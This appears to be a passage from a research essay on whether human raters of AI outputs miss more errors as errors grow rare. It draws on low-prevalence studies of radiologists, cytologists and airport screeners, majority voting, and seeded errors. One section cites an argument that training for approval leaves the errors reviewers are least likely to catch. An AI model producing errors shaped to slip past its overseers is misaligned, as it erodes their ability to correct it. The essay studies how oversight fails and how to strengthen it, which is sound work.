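| Miss rate | 30% | 12% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The values in the last two rows are approximate because they come from applying the standard formulas to the group averages. The rise in misses was statistically significant, but the fall in false alarms was not. In the clinic, radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were possible to see.

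The higher c is consistent with a growing reluctance to flag cases, but that doesn't explain the whole result. If the radiologists had kept a d′ of 1.8 and only demanded more evidence, a miss rate of 30% would have come with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, half of what Evans and colleagues observed. Either the radiologists also searched less well in the clinic, as they would if they stopped too soon, or chance played a part, since the difference amounts to five mammograms out of 50 healthy cases.

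The two conditions also differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues considered whether the radiologists might have been less motivated in the clinic, but thought the opposite more likely because the radiologists believed they were reading real patients' mammograms there. That reasonably addresses the concern about carelessness, but the consequences of a decision also differed. Recalling a healthy woman for tests takes up her time and worries her, while a false alarm in the laboratory harms nobody. Radiologists might therefore flag more readily in the laboratory even if cancers were equally rare there.

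No experiment could have changed only the prevalence. Radiologists would have noticed at once that something was wrong if the prevalence in the clinic had risen even to 10%, and a laboratory test at 1% would have needed thousands of normal mammograms. But Evans and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The result hardly changed when they left out cases that a radiologist had seen in both phases. The pattern was also the same when they counted only clinical readings by the six radiologists who later took part in the laboratory phase, although these were just 41% of the total.

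The shift was small compared with what the formula for the best criterion implies. If radiologists expected cancer in 0.3% of cases in the clinic, the odds against it were about 330 to 1 there and 1 to 1 in the laboratory. If the relative harm of misses and false alarms were the same in both places, c should have risen by more than 3, but it rose by less than 0.5. The radiologists' criterion in the clinic would be best only if a missed cancer were about 270 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with less than twice as bad in the laboratory. High stakes may have kept them from becoming nearly as reluctant to flag cases as rarity alone would warrant, though they still missed more cancers in the clinic. Raters who lose little by approving a wrong output have less reason to keep flagging errors as errors become rare.

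A developer who tests raters on a set with many errors may underestimate how many they will miss in real use. If the test gave the same 12% miss rate as the laboratory session, the developer would expect about 1.2 wrong approvals per 1,000 outputs from a model that is wrong 1% of the time. If the raters then missed errors at the same rate as the radiologists in the clinic, there would be 3 wrong approvals per 1,000.

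### Cytologists and airport officers

Two years earlier, Karla Evans, Wolfe and others had tested two groups of cytologists, who look for abnormal cells in cervical screening. One group worked in Boston and the other in South Wales. Both judged photographs of cells taken through a microscope, with abnormalities in 2% or 5% of the images at low prevalence and in half of them at high prevalence. The task was the same at both levels, so differences between clinic and laboratory didn't affect the comparison.

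| | Miss rate at 50% prevalence | Miss rate at 2% or 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 17% | 30% |
| South Wales | 27% | 42% |

The two rows aren't comparable because the groups saw different images. But within each group, professionals judging material from their own field missed a much larger share of abnormalities when these were rare. The South Wales cytologists also had to mark where they saw an abnormality, so they had less opportunity for the kind of guessing that Peltier and Becker found.

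Vaccination against the human papillomavirus should make serious cervical abnormalities less common, and the researchers warned that cytologists may then miss a larger share of those that remain. Raters are in much the same position when an AI model improves and its errors become rarer.

Miss rates rose by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.8 for the cytologists and 2.5 for the radiologists, compared with about 4 in the 2005 tool search. But the professionals had harder targets and already missed more of them at 50% prevalence, which limits how many times larger their miss rates could become. Their smaller increases therefore may not mean that expertise partly protected them. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in their meta-analysis.

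In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues reported on 125 newly trained US airport security officers who searched simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. Threats appeared in no more than 5% of the bags in some blocks and in half of the bags in another. The officers detected a larger share of the threats when threats were common. They had more reason to try hard than student volunteers do, since they were being assessed for a real job.

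However, the officers got feedback on each bag only in the block where threats were common, so the feedback may explain part of their better performance there. They were also new to the job, so the comparison tests training more than experience. Long practice doesn't seem to help with a related task, since *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals fail to detect fake identity cards when these are rare.

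The officers received no feedback while threats were rare, and the radiologists in the clinic received almost none. Evans and colleagues revealed that a case was planted only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it, so no radiologist learned of a miss. These results count against the view that people don't become reluctant to flag without feedback. However, the radiologists knew from years of practice that cancer is rare, which may have had the same effect as being told the prevalence.

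Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with feedback after every trial may overstate how large the effect is in workplaces, but the mammography study found a large rise in misses in a workplace.

### Very rare items in a smartphone game

A particular kind of target can be far rarer than targets as a whole. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs give the example of architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue that can be a sign of cancer. About 0.5% of screening mammograms show a cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show this sign.

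Players of *Airport Scanner* missed almost three quarters of the rarest items. The logarithm of an item's frequency accounted for 92% of the variation in detection rates (adjusted R² = 0.92). If some items had been harder to see for reasons unrelated to rarity, detection rates would have varied much more among items of similar frequency. But the fit could also be this close if the game's designers had made the rarest items the hardest to recognise.

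A game lets researchers measure how detection changes over a wider range of item frequencies than any laboratory could cover, and with so many searches, chance has little influence on the result. But researchers can't use it to estimate how often trained officers miss real weapons, because players choose to take part, lose only points when they fail, and may be playing somewhere distracting, such as a bus. Players also lack long training in what each item looks like, so they may miss an item because they have hardly ever seen it, while an officer who has studied pictures of it might do much better.

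Players kept finding other illegal items, so a general belief that there is nothing to find can't explain why they were poor at detecting the rarest ones. Their poor detection fits better with Godwin and colleagues' finding that people are worse at recognising a rare target when they get little practice with its appearance. Similarly, if a model often gets dates wrong but invents a drug interaction only once in 10,000 answers, its raters could stay alert to errors in general and still be likely to miss the invented interaction.

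### Radiologists reading sets that were half cancers

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had new readers judge mammograms that radiologists at the Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden had already judged in routine screening. The new readers saw them in a set where cancer was common. It covered 758 women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years of the mammogram.

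Three radiologists shared the new readings. Two of them read each case separately, and if either flagged it, two of the three discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. They didn't know how many cases were cancers. After at least six weeks, they read the set again with a commercial AI system that gave each mammogram a score and marked suspicious areas.

| | Original screening | Half cancers, without AI | Half cancers, with AI |
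|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 39% | 19% | 25% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 33% | 14% |
| d′ | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

These results were recorded after discussion, and the d′ and c values were again calculated by applying the standard formulas to group totals. Without AI, the new readers missed half as many cancers as the original readers but recalled about twenty times as many healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and unintentionally became more willing to flag cases. If so, the readers worked out the prevalence from the images, without feedback.

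The new readers may also have raised more false alarms because they had less information. The original radiologists could see earlier mammograms, biopsy history and any symptoms the women had reported, while the new readers had only the current images. An unusual patch of tissue is less alarming if it looked the same two years before. The missing information probably explains much of the lower d′ and some of the false alarms. It doesn't explain why the new readers missed fewer cancers, since having less information should have made them miss more.

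The figures also favour the original readers because their recalls led directly to some of the diagnoses. If they missed a slow-growing cancer, it might not have been found within two years, and the case would then have been counted as healthy. Their true miss rate may therefore have been higher than 39%, which would make the gap between the two conditions larger.

By the standard formulas, sensitivity (d′) was lower in the clinic than in the test in the Boston mammography study, but higher in the clinic in the Swedish one. Differences in setting can raise or lower d′, so neither study is good evidence about how rarity affects radiologists' ability to tell cancers from normal cases. In both studies, radiologists had a higher criterion in ordinary screening than in the test, consistent with most of the laboratory research, and missed at least twice as large a share of the cancers.

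The AI system partly reversed the change in the Swedish readers. The researchers used a cut-off score that an earlier study had set to match the average radiologist's false-alarm rate in ordinary screening. At that cut-off, the system on its own missed 31% of the cancers and flagged 4% of the healthy women. Readers who saw its output moved towards those figures. In their individual readings, the first reader changed 66 verdicts from positive to negative and 2 from negative to positive, and the second reader changed 102 and 4. Of the 168 flags they withdrew, 57 were on women who had cancer.

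Overall, the radiologists with AI missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had previously missed, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women and took 13 seconds per case instead of 21. Their d′ rose, so the system helped them tell cancers from healthy tissue, but it also led them to adopt a cut-off meant for a population in which cancer is rare. They had always read the set without AI first, so familiarity with the images may explain some of the changes, including the faster reading.

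Some hospitals may use AI to sort mammograms into high-risk and low-risk lists before anyone reads them. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists to miss a larger share of the cancers in the low-risk list, because they would know it contains few. A developer would create the same situation by using an automated checker to remove the obvious errors and sending raters only the outputs that passed.

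## Whether the effect carries over to people judging AI outputs

Radiologists and airport officers search images, while raters mostly read AI-written text or code. Some writers on AI oversight assume this difference doesn't matter. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, argues that a more accurate model can cost more to check, because human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. That may be true, but the argument rests on evidence about inspectors. The closest evidence about raters comes from people who label images to train AI models.

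### Labelling blood cells for training data

Like raters, labellers judge one item after another, and a developer combines several people's verdicts and trains a model on the result. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the blood-cell experiment in which Trueblood and colleagues told people the prevalence before each block. The 96 students classified cells as cancerous (blasts) or non-cancerous. For 39 of them, blasts made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells in each block. The other 57 started with 50% blasts and then moved to 10% or 90%.

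At 10% prevalence, students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. Labellers who had to infer the prevalence from the items might react less strongly.

### Why a majority vote can add to the misses

Developers often collect several verdicts on each item and go with the majority, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out. Epping and colleagues simulated this by drawing seven students' judgements of each image at random, taking the majority verdict and repeating this 100 times. In most conditions the majority made fewer mistakes than a single student. But at 10% prevalence, it missed more blasts as the number of votes rose from one to seven. False alarms increased in the same way at 90% prevalence.

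The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose three raters judge a wrong output independently, and each has a chance p of rejecting it. The majority rejects it if all three do, which has a probability of p³, or if exactly two do, which has a probability of 3p²(1 − p). The majority's chance of catching the error is therefore

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is smaller than p whenever p is below one half:

| Chance that one rater catches the error | Chance that a majority of three catches it |
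|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% |
| 70% | 78.4% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 21.6% |

Voting exaggerates whatever most individuals tend to do. The students' miss rate at 10% prevalence was only just above one half, so the formula predicts little harm. The rate would rise from 51.1% to 51.6% with three votes and to about 52.4% with seven. The larger loss is the money a developer would pay for six extra verdicts that don't reduce the miss rate.

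Majority voting can also help less than expected when the average rater catches well over half of the errors. If each rater independently had a 30% chance of missing any given error, a majority of three would miss 21.6% of them. But suppose each rater has a 10% chance of missing two thirds of the errors and a 70% chance of missing the rest. The average miss rate is still 30%, yet the majority misses 28%, because it catches nearly all the easy errors and misses most of the hard ones. A strong model's errors may be closer to the second case if they are more convincing.

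A developer could instead reject an output if any one of three raters flags it. If each rater misses 51.1% of errors and their misses are independent, the three together would miss only 13%. They would also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs, the three together would reject 14%. The choice of rule matters for training too, since AI models trained on the crowd's labels in Epping and colleagues' second study reproduced most of the crowd's misses.

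### Learning how reliable a model is

Unlike a labeller, who starts from a picture, a rater starts from an answer an AI has already given. A study can test for a low-prevalence effect here only if it varies how often the AI is wrong and counts the errors people miss. Most studies of people checking AI work do only one of these.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five had failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The bids measured reliance on the tool rather than error detection, and no participant had to find an error that was hard to spot.

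The bids show that people notice an error rate and act on it, though perhaps too little. A risk-neutral participant who expected the tool to keep succeeding 90%, 70% or 50% of the time should have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents. The actual bids fell by 6 cents over that range instead of 20. Participants had to write their own prompts, so they may have had good reason to doubt they would match the earlier successes. Still, if raters also adjust slowly, they may stay more suspicious of an improved model than its error rate warrants.

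In a much larger experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) measured how many errors 2,784 crowdworkers caught when checking figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The first three figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the rest. This made no meaningful difference to how many later errors they caught.

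This result is weak evidence against a low-prevalence effect, because errors never became rare. Four of the last seven figures were wrong for every participant, and a run of three correct answers is very short compared with the hundreds of trials in a search experiment.

If raters weigh the effort of checking, they should flag fewer figures when they have to type in the right value afterwards, and workers in the same experiment did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth should also have had an effect, but it had none, although it was only £0.75 and most workers could expect not to win it. Workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it because they missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. Flagging more readily helps accuracy when more than half of the figures are wrong, as they were here. At an error rate of 1%, it could make the sceptics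 less accurate than the workers who liked AI.

Outside experiments, it is hard to tell whether reviewers approve more of a model's output because they have relaxed or because the model has improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) examined seven months of reviews of AI-written code in public repositories and found that reviewers approved more of it over time. The overall change in their behaviour was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The code may have improved during those months, and the study did not count the defects that reviewers let through.

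People also adjust their effort from one item to the next. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put less effort into items where the AI's prediction was confident. A confident prediction suggests that errors are rare among such items, so the finding gives some support to the view that people check less when they expect fewer errors.

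### High miss rates when errors are common

People can miss most of an AI's errors even when errors are frequent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks and failed a visible check in two others. In the last two, it passed the check but contained a silent defect, such as mishandling an unusual input. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

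Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, a miss rate of 61%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The error rate was held at four tasks in six, so rarity can't explain the misses.

One result hints at an effect of recent experience. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but the second figure comes from six people. Participants caught silent defects about as often before any visible failure in a round as after one.

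The participants also caught more silent defects in the second round (51%) than in the first (28%), after seeing how their first three programs had done. Practice may explain some of this. If feedback helped, it was probably because it mostly showed them defects they had missed. Feedback on the outputs of a model that is nearly always right would mostly confirm approvals, which in the search experiments makes people more reluctant to flag anything.

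Radiologists show a similar weakness. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. This experiment, too, measured detection at a single error rate. It had no group whose early suggestions were wrong, so it can't show whether the ten correct ones made the radiologists less careful.

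People don't always defer to AI, however. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI than when it came from a person. Their odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high. Cancers were more common among the study's cases than in ordinary screening, so the readers had good reason to stay alert.

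### Cancer-detection aids that fail

Research on software that marks suspicious areas of a mammogram comes closer to addressing the two questions together. It involves two easily confused rates: how often cancer is present and how often the software is wrong.

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, trained students to search mammograms, 10% of which contained a cancer. The software marked 60% of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 20% and left the other 20% unmarked. Students missed the most cancers, and were most reluctant to report one, when there was no mark. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the marks with written verdicts in four experiments with 152 students. Again, students were more reluctant to report a cancer when the software raised no alert. The gap in misses between images with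 and without an alert was larger when a verdict appeared on every image than when one appeared only to warn of a cancer. Both papers measured detection and kept the software's accuracy fixed.

Patterson and Kunar call this over-reliance, but some of it may be a sensible response to the odds. In each experiment, the AI had missed a cancer in 10 of the 190 images without an alert (about 5%), while 20 of the 110 images with an alert contained one (about 18%). Because cancer was rarer without an alert, the best strategy was to require stronger evidence before reporting it in those images. The experiments can't separate this strategy from plain trust in the software, since they didn't vary how often images without an alert contained a cancer.

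Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested two levels of cancer prevalence, but in separate experiments. A strong warning about the software's fallibility reduced misses when half of the mammograms contained a mass. When only 10% did, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses. Kunar also describes an experiment by Drew and colleagues in which a wrong mark did more harm when targets were rare.

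Making cancers rarer also makes the software's failures to mark them rarer. If it fails to mark 40% of cancers, 20% of all images contain an unmarked cancer at 50% prevalence, but only 4% do at 10% prevalence. These comparisons therefore come closest to showing that people miss more AI errors when such errors are rare. But the cancers also became rarer, and people might have missed more of them even without the software.

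None of these studies both varied how often a language model was wrong and counted the errors that people missed. Lijo did both, but the reviewer was an AI model. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), this gap is typical of the field, and most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or confined to artificial checking tasks.

### How rating differs from visual search

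Raters of long outputs are slow to learn how rare errors are. At nine minutes per program and an error rate of 1%, a rater would see one wrong program every 15 hours on average. After a day of 50 programs, there is a 61% chance that none was wrong. At an error rate of 0.1%, that chance would be 95%, so a rater who sees no errors in a day still can't easily tell which of the two models produced the programs. Volunteers in search experiments see hundreds of displays in a session and can learn from them how common targets are. Raters of long outputs may depend more on what they have heard about the model.

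An error can also be an omission, such as a warning missing from medical advice. Omissions may not be much harder for people to catch than false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the false statements.

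What raters look for depends on what they expect a model to get wrong. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of code review, 12 of the participants (37.5%) changed what they looked for when a label attributed the code to a language model. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect fewer logic errors and more quality or consistency problems. A rater with these expectations could keep rejecting clumsy code while approving code that gives wrong results, and the overall rejection rate would not show the change.

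Quality often comes in degrees, and raters may score outputs instead of marking them right or wrong. Suppose a rater's growing trust in a model adds one point to every score. The ranking of that rater's scores stays the same, so a developer who uses only the ranking is unaffected. But if the developer bases the model's reward on the score itself, wrong outputs would earn a higher reward than before.

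Comparing two answers avoids the criterion problem, but pairs with exactly one wrong answer become rare as models improve. If answers are wrong independently with probability p, the share of such pairs is 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at an error rate of 50%, 18% at 10% and 2% at 1%. Two answers to the same question are often wrong together, which makes these pairs even rarer. With a good model, a rater who always chose the better-written answer would seldom pick a wrong answer over a right one, and so might stop checking the facts. The rater would then miss a larger share of errors through lack of effort, even without any reluctance to flag them.

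Developers can also keep errors common as models improve by choosing prompts that are hard for the model, but raters may then misjudge the answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. When the model gave neither sources nor an explanation, participants agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers and only 67.2% of its right ones. If the model had received a reward of 1 for each agreement, its wrong answers would have had a higher average reward than its right ones, and training would have made it worse. The paper attributes this result to its choice of questions, so the result doesn't describe AI answers in general, but it does show that hard prompts need raters who can answer them.

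### How harder errors imitate an effect of rarity

As a model improves, its errors usually change in kind as well as in number. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that training for human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves those they are least likely to catch. Reviewers would then miss a larger share of errors as errors became rarer, even if the rarity itself did not affect them.

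Beck and colleagues' results give a sense of the possible size. Their crowdworkers caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for reporting emissions. Suppose an invented upgrade cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%, mostly by removing the first two kinds:

| Kind of error | Miss rate | Errors per 1,000, old model | Errors per 1,000, new model |
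|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented | 18% | 40 | 1 |
| Wrong year or category | 23% | 40 | 1 |
| Breaks the reporting rules | 69% | 20 | 8 |
| **All errors** | | **100** | **10** |

The overall miss rate rises from 30% to 59%, although workers catch each kind of error just as often as before. In the 2005 tool search, the miss rate also roughly doubled over the same fall in prevalence. A developer who saw only the overall figures could easily confuse a change in the mix of errors with the low-prevalence effect.

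False alarms don't always show whether raters have become more reluctant to flag errors. In this example they stay the same, which would rule out reluctance. But a better model may also write more fluently, making all its outputs look more trustworthy. If every output, right or wrong, arouses one standard deviation less suspicion in Rater A from the first section, and Rater A keeps the same cut-off, Rater A's hit and false-alarm rates fall to exactly those of Rater B. The formulas then give the same d′ as before and a higher c, the usual sign of growing reluctance, even though Rater A requires as much evidence as before. To separate the effect of rarer errors from that of more fluent writing, a study has to show people the same outputs at different error rates.

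### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would mix the same 100 wrong outputs with correct ones so that 50%, 10% or 1% of what a rater sees is wrong. At each error rate, half the raters would get feedback after every verdict and half would get none, which makes six groups. No rater would be told the error rate in advance. Every group should also see the same 100 borderline correct outputs, so that a change in false alarms reflects the raters and not the outputs.

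At an error rate of 1%, it takes 10,000 outputs to include 100 errors. If raters miss 30 of them, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) ≈ 0.09

so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 39%. That is enough to detect a large effect but not a modest one. If the true miss rates were 16% at one level and 30% at another, as in the tool search, the experiment would have about a two in three chance of finding a significant difference. Halving the margin would take 400 verdicts on wrong outputs, and so 40,000 outputs at the 1% level. These figures treat every verdict as independent. Differences between raters would widen the margin, while using the same errors in each group would make the comparison more precise.

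Sessions also have to be equally long in every group, or fatigue could be mistaken for an effect of rarity. Twenty raters per group could each judge 500 outputs, with five of the test errors at the same positions in each session. Each rater in the 10% group would see another 45 errors in place of correct outputs, and each rater in the 50% group another 245. These extra errors should be of the same kinds as the test errors, because a run of easy errors might teach raters to look in the wrong places. The six groups would produce 60,000 verdicts, which would take 500 hours at 30 seconds each. Judging programs at nine minutes each would take 9,000 hours, so it is more practical to start with short answers.

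The four views make different predictions as errors become rarer:

| View | Misses of the test errors | Rejections of borderline correct outputs | Time per correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters demand more evidence | Rise with or without feedback | Fall | Not the main cause |
| Raters answer too fast or stop too soon | Rise with or without feedback | May fall | Falls |
| Reluctance depends on feedback | Rise only with feedback | Fall with feedback, hold steady or rise without it | Not the main cause |
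| Raters check less because it pays less | Rise once raters learn that errors are rare | May fall | Falls |

The second and fourth views look much alike here, and a higher penalty for misses would help to separate them.

Researchers would need to check the outputs labeled correct carefully beforehand. If 0.5% of them contained an unnoticed error, the true error rate in the 1% group would be about 1.5%, and raters who caught those errors would appear to raise false alarms. Using math problems with known answers, or small programs with exhaustive tests, would keep this risk low.

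Two more groups could measure whether people also miss more errors because a new model's errors are more convincing. Both would see errors at a rate of 10%, but one would see the old model's errors and the other the new model's. If misses rose more between these groups than between the 10% and 1% groups, developers would have more reason to worry about errors becoming convincing than about errors becoming rare.

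## Whether seeding known errors restores detection

A developer can keep errors common for raters, even when the model seldom makes any, by mixing in outputs already known to be wrong. If a share e of the model's own outputs is wrong and the developer adds k seeded errors for every natural output, the share of wrong outputs that raters see is

(e + k) / (1 + k)

If a model is wrong 1% of the time, adding 100 seeded errors to 1,000 natural outputs raises the share of outputs that contain errors to 10%. Raising it to 50% takes 980 seeded errors.

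Because the developer knows the right verdict on seeded errors, they can also be used to give raters feedback and to count how many the raters miss. Most schemes raise prevalence, give feedback and measure performance all at once, so when detection improves, it is hard to tell why. Feedback alone is unlikely to restore detection, since it tends to make people more reluctant to flag rare targets, and *When experience does not promote expertise* reports no support for using it to reduce misses in identity checks.

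### Decoys and bursts of common targets

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007 to make targets seem more common. One method was to add decoys, extra targets that appeared often. When volunteers were looking for any tool, they found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of displays did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. If misses came only from a habit of answering "absent", the bottles should have helped, because they gave volunteers a reason to answer "present" almost half the time.

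Short bursts of frequent targets worked better. Volunteers practised on 300 simulated bags, half of which held a weapon, and then judged 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback. Wolfe and colleagues inserted ten bursts of 40 bags among these, with weapons in half the bags and feedback for the volunteers. The miss rate at 2% prevalence was no higher than in the bursts. False alarms also rose and d′ stayed about the same, so the volunteers had remained readier to report a weapon when they judged the ordinary bags. The 400 extra bags raised the overall prevalence to about 16%.

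The cytologists and newly trained airport officers described earlier also had bursts. Both groups became readier to report a target during the bursts and in the low-prevalence images that followed, and their d′ rose too. Chen and Howe suggest that rarity had lowered sensitivity in those two tasks, leaving a loss that the bursts could reverse. The rise in d′ is unlikely to be an artifact of how it is calculated, because when Sterchi and colleagues told security officers to report items more readily, the officers' calculated d′ fell. But a burst with feedback also trains people, and the newly trained officers may have learned more about what weapons look like.

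It isn't clear how long the effect of a burst lasts. Chen and Howe cite studies in which it wore off within a few dozen trials. But in Wolfe's study of people labelling skin images, a block with feedback still affected verdicts after breaks of more than a day. Depending on which result applies to them, raters who judge 50 programs a day might need a burst every morning or only once a week.

### Single seeded targets spread through the work

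Becker and colleagues compared seeding targets in bursts with scattering them one at a time. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays for a T among Ls at 10% prevalence, without feedback. Each student did this twice, once without extra displays and once with 50 extra displays, each followed by the right answer for three seconds. Some students got the extra displays in one block, and half of those displays had a T. The others got them at random points in the session, and all of them had a T.

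Both arrangements raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays by similar amounts. Students also took longer to answer "absent" (about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8), and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Scattered targets have the practical advantage of showing an employer when a person's performance drops during the day.

The steady false-alarm rate is weak evidence for Becker and colleagues' conclusion that the students had become better at finding targets, because false alarms were so rare. In their fourth experiment, the hit rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. If the students had only lowered their criterion, a false-alarm rate of 1% would have risen to about 1.5%, too small a change to notice. The eye-tracking experiment, in which students looked first at letters that resembled the commonly seeded target, is better evidence of a real improvement.

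The benefit depended on what Becker and colleagues seeded. In the second experiment, 160 students searched for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. Detection of a target improved most when it appeared in all of the seeded displays, improved somewhat when it appeared in a fifth of them, and didn't improve when it appeared in none. Seeded targets don't have to be exact copies of the ordinary ones, since the 2007 bursts used different guns and knives from the ordinary bags. But if the same thing happened in rating, seeding wrong sums would help raters catch other wrong sums without helping them catch invented references.

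The fourth experiment separated prevalence from feedback. All 81 students got seeded displays, but only some were told the right answers. One letter appeared in 80% of the seeded displays, and its hit rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The other appeared in 20%, and its hit rate rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. The gain from seeding did not depend reliably on feedback, so most of it probably came from the higher prevalence.

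Feedback may still help, because students without it missed about 30% of the seeded targets, and a target that nobody notices can't make targets seem more common. Detection of the less frequent letter improved only in the group with feedback. That group also found more targets overall (75% compared with 68%), but the gap was not reliably larger in the seeded block than in the control block, where neither group got feedback. The gap may partly reflect a chance difference between the groups. Unnoticed targets could matter more for raters, because a rater who approves a convincing seeded error and never hears about it sees the output as one more sign that the model is reliable.

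### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports have long used seeding, which they call threat image projection (TIP). The software inserts an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife from a library into the image of a passenger's bag. When an officer presses the button for a suspected item, the software immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again without it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that TIP makes threats more common, gives officers feedback they would otherwise lack, and measures how many threats they find.

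The US Federal Aviation Administration developed its version after Congress told it in 1990 to improve the human side of airport security. Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, described how the agency would test whether TIP improved bomb detection in checked luggage at San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila. They expected the benefits of practice to last longer when it was spread over working days than when it was packed into a course, and they expected irregular timing to work better than a fixed schedule.

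There is little public evidence that TIP improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and others in which detection rates rose at airports that had adopted TIP, compared with airports that had not. Officers also found the work more engaging. But airports that adopt TIP may differ in other ways, such as training, and the comparison can't separate the effect of more frequent threats from the effects of feedback or of officers knowing that their performance is tracked. Performance data from the US system are classified, so outside researchers can't settle the question.

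TIP also leaves threats rare by laboratory standards. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports usually project threats into 1–4% of bags, and that the European airport it studied had a rate of 2.9%. Volunteers in the 2005 tool search already missed far more targets at 10% prevalence than at 50%, so officers at 2.9% could still be detecting far fewer threats than they are able to. But if detection follows the logarithm of frequency, even a small number of fictional threats could help a great deal, because real bombs are so much rarer.

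The evidence is stronger for TIP as a measure. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 officers over four years. An officer's hit rate predicted performance in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. It is easier to predict which officers will do better than to predict how many threats each will find, so an officer who finds 88% of projected threats may still find a smaller share of real ones.

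A useful score takes many seeded items. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between officers' scores reflected real differences and the rest was luck. At 2.9% prevalence, an officer has to inspect about 3,450 bags to see that many. The Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted their data, predicts the reliability of a test that is k times as long as one with reliability r:

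k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 requires about 170 projected threats, and 0.9 requires about 390. Buser and colleagues cite advice that scores should have a reliability of at least 0.8 if they have consequences for individuals, such as compulsory retraining. A developer who wanted to dismiss raters for missing seeded errors would need a similar number of seeded errors for each rater.

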